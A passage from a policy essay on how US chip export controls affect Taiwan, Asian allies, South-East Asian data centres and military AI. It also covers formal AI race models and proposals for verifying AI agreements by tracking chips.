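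A broader version of the argument is that the United States might defend Taiwan partly because American companies need its chips. North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. But the US government is also trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and in a January 2026 trade deal Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in American technology production. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had earlier asked for half of the chips Americans use to be made in the United States, but Taiwan's government refused. The new factories will take years to build, so the United States will still depend heavily on Taiwan for the rest of this decade.

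### Does denying chips make war more likely?

Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst, argued in 2025 that if dependence on Taiwan deters China from attacking, cutting China off from Taiwanese chips should give it less to lose by doing so. He added that a war would then hurt the United States more than China, because American AI companies would lose their processors while Chinese companies would already have learned to do without them. He wanted to let Chinese companies use TSMC again and to tighten the controls on chipmaking machines instead.

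Supporters of the controls reply that the controls also weaken the PLA, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. Whether this outweighs the lower cost of war depends on the size of each effect. Suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 points, see a 50% chance of success and expect a war to cost 60 points. They would not attack, because the expected gain of 50 points is 10 below the cost. Now suppose that chip denial lowers the expected cost of war by 2 points. War becomes slightly less attractive if chip denial also cuts the chance of success to 47%, which widens the gap to 11 points, but slightly more attractive if it cuts the chance only to 49%, which narrows the gap to 9.

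These numbers are invented, but both real effects are probably small. The controls seem to have delayed most military uses of AI by months at most, and the main obstacles to an invasion are ships, terrain and the American and Japanese forces nearby. A war would also do China so much other damage that losing access to advanced chips could be only a modest part of the total. The net effect could therefore go in either direction.

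Denying China chips could also give it a reason to attack sooner. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a state that expects to be cut off may fight before it grows weaker. His best-known example is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo. The same logic would apply to chips only if Chinese leaders expected a lasting decline and believed that war would prevent it.

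Chip export controls do not clearly give China the motive to seize Taiwan that the 1941 oil embargo gave Japan to seize oil fields. Japan's navy could not operate without imported oil, whereas the PLA can fight without H100s. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields that still worked, but China could not run TSMC's factories just by capturing them. China's own chip industry is growing, so its leaders may think they will be in a stronger position if they wait. The case for such a motive would be stronger if they became convinced that American AI was about to give the United States a decisive military advantage.

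China's behaviour since 2022 gives no sign of such an effect. It held its largest exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited the island. Later exercises followed speeches by Taiwan's president or American arms sales, and in its statements about them China complained of separatism and foreign interference. Exercises are only an indirect guide to decisions about war, though, and a government would not necessarily announce that chips had influenced it.

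China's government is trying to replace foreign chips regardless of the American controls. Easing those controls would therefore restore Taiwan's silicon shield only if Beijing let Chinese companies depend on Taiwan again.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan joined the controls on chipmaking equipment in July 2023, when it began requiring licences for 23 types of machine. The rule does not name China, but China was the obvious target. China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, nevertheless rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% in each of the next two years. Chinese factories were buying older machines that the rule did not cover, partly to stockpile them. Joining therefore cost Japan little at first, but Tokyo Electron now has more to lose if the United States asks for broader controls.

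China has made clear that it could retaliate. According to press reports in 2024, Toyota privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed for cars if Japan tightened its export controls further. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, though it was responding to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's statement that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, not to Japan's export controls.

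For South Korea the main issue is memory, since Samsung and SK Hynix have needed an American licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. The same controls covered chipmaking machines from South Korea but exempted those from Japan. Holland & Knight (2024), an American law firm, notes that some of the organisations BIS added to the Entity List that month were in Singapore and in two US allies, Japan and South Korea.

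Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American equipment. For several years, a standing exemption let the two companies import it. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced the exemption with approvals that last one year. The United States can therefore put pressure on South Korea every year by delaying a renewal. China can also put pressure on South Korea by steering Chinese buyers to ChangXin, the Chinese memory maker.

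In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and companies. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei planned to compete for the same customers by selling its own AI chips there from the last quarter of 2026. South Korea's defence ministry has been more cautious about Chinese AI, and blocked DeepSeek on its computers in February 2025.

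The United States has also tried to organise its partners through Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI that it launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore signed it, and India joined two months after the launch. The declaration contains no binding export rules, so each government still decides how closely to follow American policy.

### Australia and India

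Australia has closer access to American technology than almost any other country. AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with Britain and the United States, includes joint work on AI and autonomous systems as well as submarines. Since September 2024, approved Australian companies have been able to receive most American military technology without individual licences.

To get this exemption, Australia had to adopt stricter controls of its own. Its 2024 law makes it an offence to share some controlled technology with certain foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. A university laboratory may therefore need permission before a Chinese researcher joins a project. The exemption excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies and does not guarantee access to commercial AI. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's strongest models applied to all foreign nationals,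 including Australians.

India's arrangements with the United States are looser. The two governments began a technology initiative in 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, with plans for joint work on AI, chips and autonomous weapons. But a month earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had limited how much computing power India could import. The Trump administration dropped that rule, then imposed tariffs of up to 50% on Indian goods in August 2025, partly because India was buying Russian oil. In a February 2026 trade framework, the two governments promised more trade in AI processors.

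India does not want to depend on one partner, and it still uses a great deal of Russian military equipment. American officials worry that Russia could learn about any technology operated alongside that equipment. These worries predate the chip controls and would limit US-India cooperation even without the controls.

### Data centres in South-East Asia

The November 2026 rule affects Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia more than any other American control so far, because it covers both the chips they import and the computing they rent to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region as a neutral meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand. The rule makes it much harder for the region to rent American computing to Chinese companies.

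No public data show how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the working capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45% even on the lower estimate. Her claim that the licence threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre is overstated. The threshold counts the computing that goes to Chinese companies, so a large centre with one small Chinese tenant could stay below it.

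China would also lose a good deal of computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. Two-thirds of the rented computing is in South-East Asia, so the region would supply about 15% of all the computing power China uses. ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 imply that rented computing was closer to a third of the total, which would make the region's share larger.

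Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion). A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that operators in the region have signed for may never materialise. Operators had reserved electricity for future Chinese customers because the expected profit exceeded the penalty for not using it.

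*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November, a few days before the United States announced the rule, that lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls must therefore have caused this first drop. Garcia Herrero finds that banks from the region provided 31% of the large shared loans for its data centres, against 12% from Chinese banks, so local lenders would bear much of the loss from failed projects.

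American cloud companies may take over some of the space. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that their exemption gives them an advantage over other operators in Thailand. The two largest operators with Chinese ties, Bridge and DayOne, do not qualify for the exemption, and both depend heavily on ByteDance.

### How the four governments answered

None of the four governments defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, adding, "We cannot simply accuse". Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. It is now considering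 a law to monitor how data centres use chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Malaysia, which had no blacklist of its own, in effect enforced the American one by telling data centres not to host or serve the companies. One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

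Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. He also offered to help American officials carry out checks. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used 1% of its chips. Companies often pay in Singapore for chips that go straight to another country, so the difference does not mean that the rest were smuggled.

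Checks have their limits. BIS inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025 but didn't blacklist the company until seventeen months later. Singapore is now negotiating "trusted access" to American technology for legitimate users, which would probably require more frequent inspections or more information about customers.

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Earlier in 2026, its officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested and found server racks without their processors, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

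Thai officials were the most confident. The Board of Investment said the rule would not affect Thailand because its main digital investors are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). But bangkokbiznews reported in December 2026 that TDRI, a Thai research institute, expected the rule to affect data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht. TDRI said the risk to each project depended partly on how close it was to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero's estimate supports TDRI's view for data centres already operating. The Board of Investment may still be right about future ones if most of the large projects under construction are American.

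### Chinese chips and Chinese models

A government that finds American chips hard to get could buy from Huawei. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei's hardware for a $494 million national AI project. The aim was more control over the country's data. Malaysia was considering Huawei two months before the November rule, so the rule cannot have been the cause. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) adds that Malaysia had not announced a decision.

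In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models, days after BIS had warned that using those chips could break American law. The government withdrew the announcement almost immediately.

Huawei's limited output is another obstacle. If a 910C costs about $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer Huawei chip, the whole Malaysian budget would buy about 25,000. That is about 6% of the 910Cs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese customers already want more than Huawei can supply, so China's government would have to decide that winning a foreign customer was worth leaving some Chinese companies short.

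Chinese models have spread further because anyone can download them. In 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Thai developer of the Typhoon models has also used Qwen. These models can run on American chips, so a country can use Chinese models without buying Chinese hardware. The November rule may encourage their use, since a local company can run an open-weight model on a few servers without relying on a foreign developer's service.

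### Military AI programmes in the region

The table gives a documented example of military AI work in each country.

| Country | Military AI work in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | The state weapons institute agreed to use drone software from Auterion, an American company, that can coordinate swarms |
| Japan | Guidelines for research on weapons that use AI, and about 100 billion yen for a coastal defence system of unmanned craft called SHIELD |
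| South Korea | Korea Aerospace Industries is developing autonomous aircraft with software from the American company Shield AI |
| Australia | The Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft built by Boeing, shot down a target drone in December 2025 |
| India | The army said it had used AI to combine intelligence during the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan |
| Singapore | The defence ministry is working with the French company Mistral on language models for planning |
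| Indonesia | An agreement with the Turkish company Baykar to produce drones that can take off and land autonomously |
| Malaysia and Thailand | Both joined a February 2025 statement by South-East Asian defence ministers on cooperation in military AI |

The entry for Malaysia and Thailand describes diplomacy rather than a weapons programme. Thailand used armed drones against Cambodian forces in 2025, but this does not show that AI guided them.

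No programme in the table has a proven link to chip policy. The more obvious motives are Chinese military pressure on Taiwan and Japan, falling recruit numbers in Japan and South Korea, and the lessons of the war in Ukraine. There is also little reason to expect a strong link, because drone software mostly runs on small chips below the American export-control thresholds. A defence ministry can run a language model on a few servers, which Japan, South Korea and Australia can buy fairly easily.

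Taiwan comes closest to an exception, because it bars Chinese parts from its military drones. This rule is a form of technological decoupling and raises the cost of each drone, but it affects motors, batteries and cameras more than AI processors. Japan could face a similar problem if China's ban on dual-use exports makes parts for SHIELD scarce.

Chip policy could shape military AI more directly through the large computing centres that governments are now building. South Korea's government is due to receive some of the 260,000 Nvidia chips, and Malaysia may build its national system on Huawei chips. If either country's armed forces trained models on those machines, a decision about chip suppliers would affect what those forces could do.

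## Whether the controls make military AI safer or more dangerous

Military AI is safe to the extent that it works reliably, people control its use of force, and it does not start or widen a conflict by accident. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI that President Trump signed on 5 June, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that hits every assigned target is reliable, but it is not controllable if its operator cannot call it back.

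Some of the failures feared from military AI have already happened with older technology. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, lists human error, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of such failures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would restrict American bases.

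Accidental escalation is a more speculative risk. For instance, an unmanned American boat near Taiwan might mistake a Chinese coastguard ship for an attacker and fire on it, and Chinese systems might return fire before an officer on either side understood the mistake.

Chip controls could raise or lower these risks. A country that is further ahead can test its systems for longer, but one that feels threatened may test less.

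### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both effects in a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

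A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

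s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

The numbers in this example and the table are invented. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, so winning is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows what happens if chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 and have different effects on enmity.

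| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity doubled | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

The controls make the leader more careful only if they increase its lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. In the last row, the leader takes more risk than before even though its lead has grown.

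The model assumes one race with one winner, in which the highest score always wins, precautions always reduce speed by the same amount, and both teams feel the same enmity. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster hurts both teams equally. Military AI differs on nearly all of these points. The competition has no finish line, the United States and China both field new systems continually, and either could cause an accident. The formula is useful for showing the direction of the two effects, but not for estimating an actual risk.

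### Uncertain leads and frightened laggards

The team that is ahead does not always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the certain win with a probability:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is the leader's advantage after accounting for both sides' precautions, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If d is 0.2, the leader wins about 60% of the time when m is 2 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model gives the same result as Armstrong and colleagues' formula. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning.

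Military uses of AI differ greatly in how decisive an advantage they offer. Slightly better image recognition would hardly decide a war, so an armed force gains little by rushing it into service untested. A government that expects the first superhuman AI to settle the whole contest would be more tempted to cut corners.

The risk also depends on what each side knows. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 + e, up to 1, so a lead it does not know about does not make it more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes rivals compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but cut corners if the gap is narrow. In their model, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races.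 In the case they plot, it becomes more dangerous at m = 6, when an advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

They use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the United States learned otherwise in 1961, it had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Chip controls could encourage a similar mistake, because they drive part of China's supply into smuggling and hidden rentals. Estimates of the diverted chips alone vary so widely that a nervous official can easily choose a high one.

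Other results count against relying on a lead. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, neither side controls the whole risk, so each has less reason to be careful. In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where nobody knows the capabilities, giving both sides equal weight in the risk lowers their safety by 20% at an enmity of 0.4 and by 40% at 0.8. That version seems closer to two armed forces that both use AI.

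*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. In the model, a laggard that is moderately hostile or has little capability holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in the same model reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. Successful chip controls might produce both a wide gap and high enmity. The formula Δ/e does not capture this danger because a wider gap always makes its result safer.

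*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

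The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though the strength of this result varied with the analysis.

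These patterns need retesting because the researchers found them only after their original predictions failed. Governments also may not behave like pairs of individuals in a game, but if they do, a government's belief that its rival is careless could matter as much as the size of the gap.

### What the United States did with its lead

The main American rule on human control, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires rigorous testing and systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon overstated the directive's requirements by claiming that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop".

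The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber operations and software that is not part of a weapon. These gaps matter because cyber operations and large language models are probably among the military uses that depend most on advanced chips. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a drone could need a careful review while the program choosing its targets did not.

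American policy has recently moved towards speed. In May 2025 Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, mainly on grounds of cost and duplication. In his "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, he warned against moving too slowly. NSPM-11 then gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that.

NSPM-11 explicitly links this haste to foreign rivals. The White House complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption while competitors used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The idea is older than this administration. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some senior American military leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*,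 calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The order changes the priorities but keeps many of the safeguards. It still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, and tells agencies to prioritize reliability research. Gallego objects mainly to the deadline, which he fears leaves too little time to work out how a change might endanger troops.

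The order also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a war, but it also weakens an outside check, since a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could not withdraw its model without that approval. The issue had already come up earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

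Congress may put some of the safeguards into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave commanders with ultimate responsibility for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If it became law, a president could not drop that standard by rewriting a directive, though the phrase would still be vague.

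The timing of these changes does not fit the claim that chip controls caused the haste. The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls, and kept its requirements for human judgment and testing. The United States tightened the controls again in October 2023 and December 2024 but did not push to relax its rules on weapons as it did in 2025 and 2026, when a new administration was also allowing more chip sales to China. That administration's dislike of bureaucracy explains the change at least as well as hostility caused by the controls does.

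Hegseth's 30-day deadline for installing new models also weakens the argument that a lead makes a military more careful. American models are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, and a cautious military could use part of that time for testing, but the deadline leaves little room for it. Supporters of the controls could reply that he would have demanded even more speed if Chinese models had been as good, though nobody can test that claim.

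Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks such leads are too short to justify giving up safeguards. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. His argument is a good reason not to abolish a testing system that took years to build, but it is less persuasive about how long to test a particular model, because a delay of a few months could use up the whole lead.

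### China's rules are harder to see

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA changed its testing in 2025 or 2026. In a 2021 position paper for UN weapons talks, China said that weapons should remain under human control. But in 2018 it had proposed a very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons that governments should restrict. It covered only weapons that, among other criteria, operate without human control throughout their task and cannot be stopped. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would restrict the PLA very little.

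The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army gives Chinese leaders their own reason to distrust weapons that act independently. But the PLA also wants software to help its weaker officers, who may be the least able to notice its mistakes. Public evidence does not establish that China is careless with military AI, though NSPM-11 presents this as more or less a fact.

Chip shortages could also limit Chinese safety testing, an effect the race models leave out. Running a targeting system through a million simulated encounters may take processors away from training, and a laboratory with too few might skip some of the tests. The controls would then make Chinese weapons less reliable without stopping their deployment, endangering everyone near them. Most of the PLA's uses run on a few servers, so this is probably a problem only for the largest simulations.

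### Talking while restricting

The two governments talked about AI while the United States was tightening its controls. At their summit in California in November 2023, a month after the United States had tightened its chip rules, Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side used the meeting to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

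On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two presidents' first such statement, and it addresses the worst imaginable failure of military AI. American policy already required human control, so the statement changed little for the United States, and it includes no way to check what either country does. It also does not cover the software that would warn a president of an attack, which could be wrong even if a person made the final decision. Neither government withdrew the statement after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sixteen days later.

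Disputes over Taiwan have done more than chip controls to close official channels between the US and China. China cut off several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, before the first broad chip controls, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. US sanctions unrelated to chips also blocked a meeting in 2023, when China's defence minister, who had been sanctioned for buying Russian weapons, refused to see his American counterpart.

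Wider agreements have lost both countries' support. China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse its successor in Seoul in 2024, and neither country joined the one in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Trade led the agenda when Trump and Xi met in 2026, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that June that there was "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between their countries.

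The United Nations went a little further on 21 November 2026, when governments in Geneva agreed, after thirteen years of discussion, to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so the United States and China must both have accepted the decision. It came six days after the United States released its rule on overseas data centres.

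Chip controls could in principle give the United States something to trade for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Decoupling makes such a deal harder by restricting what the leader can share, though a government can also offer to lift a restriction. In practice, the United States has eased controls while seeking rare earths and revenue, and neither the 2025 truce nor the H200 announcement included a published Chinese promise about military AI.

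### Counting chips to check a promise

An agreement would need a way to verify compliance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) helps show why by modeling two countries deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. The model assumes that a country is completely safe if it pauses and 85% safe if it races. It assigns a value of 1 to winning safely and −C to a disaster.

Suppose two countries are equally capable, losing is worth nothing, and a country that races while its rival pauses always wins. If both pause, each gets an average of 0.5. A country that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15C, so both prefer to keep the pause if C is above about 2.3. But if one country races, the other gets 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and −0.15C by pausing, so it does better to race too. Above that value of C, each country does best by matching the other, so each needs to know whether the other is racing.

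Advanced chips are one of the few parts of AI that inspectors can count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on the export controls. Only countries whose AI rules had passed international inspection could import the best chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were at their registered locations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also propose tracking chips from factory to buyer and requiring sellers to identify their customers.

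*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check a chip's location. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, which requires extensive access but no new technology. Alternatively, the chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so copying the key to another machine in Singapore would defeat the check.

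Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were being used for. One suggestion is to group them in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones outside it. Operators could still use the chips to run models that answer users' questions, but could not easily combine them for a large training run.

Export controls help with this by keeping most advanced chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But they also create problems. Smuggled chips would be missing from even an honest registry, because their owners have strong reasons not to declare them. Tracking devices designed to enforce American export law also look like spying to the country they target, even if the same devices could later be used to verify a treaty. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American proposals to put location tracking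 in exported chips.

Separate Chinese production is the bigger difficulty. At the end of 2025, about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from Chinese-made or diverted chips, which a registry based on Nvidia's legal sales would have missed. Huawei's chips would need their own registry, with inspectors at SMIC's factories, and China would be unlikely to agree unless its inspectors could visit American data centres and TSMC's plants. As Chinese production grows, access to foreign chips will also become a weaker incentive to join.

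Time is also short. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and found that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. Meters that count a chip's calculations, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when he wrote, they would become common in late 2031 at the earliest. By then, a large share of China's new chips may come from its own factories.

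The National Institute for Public Policy objects to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon, so the usual method of counting and capping does not suit it. This is right for most military AI. Counting processors could reveal a secret training run on 50,000 of them, but not whether a drone's software had passed its tests or an officer had approved a strike. Chip checks would therefore do little for the UN's planned rules on autonomous weapons, but would be more useful for an agreement to limit the largest models.

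A small trial of location checks would have been possible in 2026, because every H200 sold to China under the January rule had to pass through the United States for testing. Officials could have recorded each chip's serial number there and offered Chinese buyers easier terms if they accepted location checks. BIS did not make this a condition.
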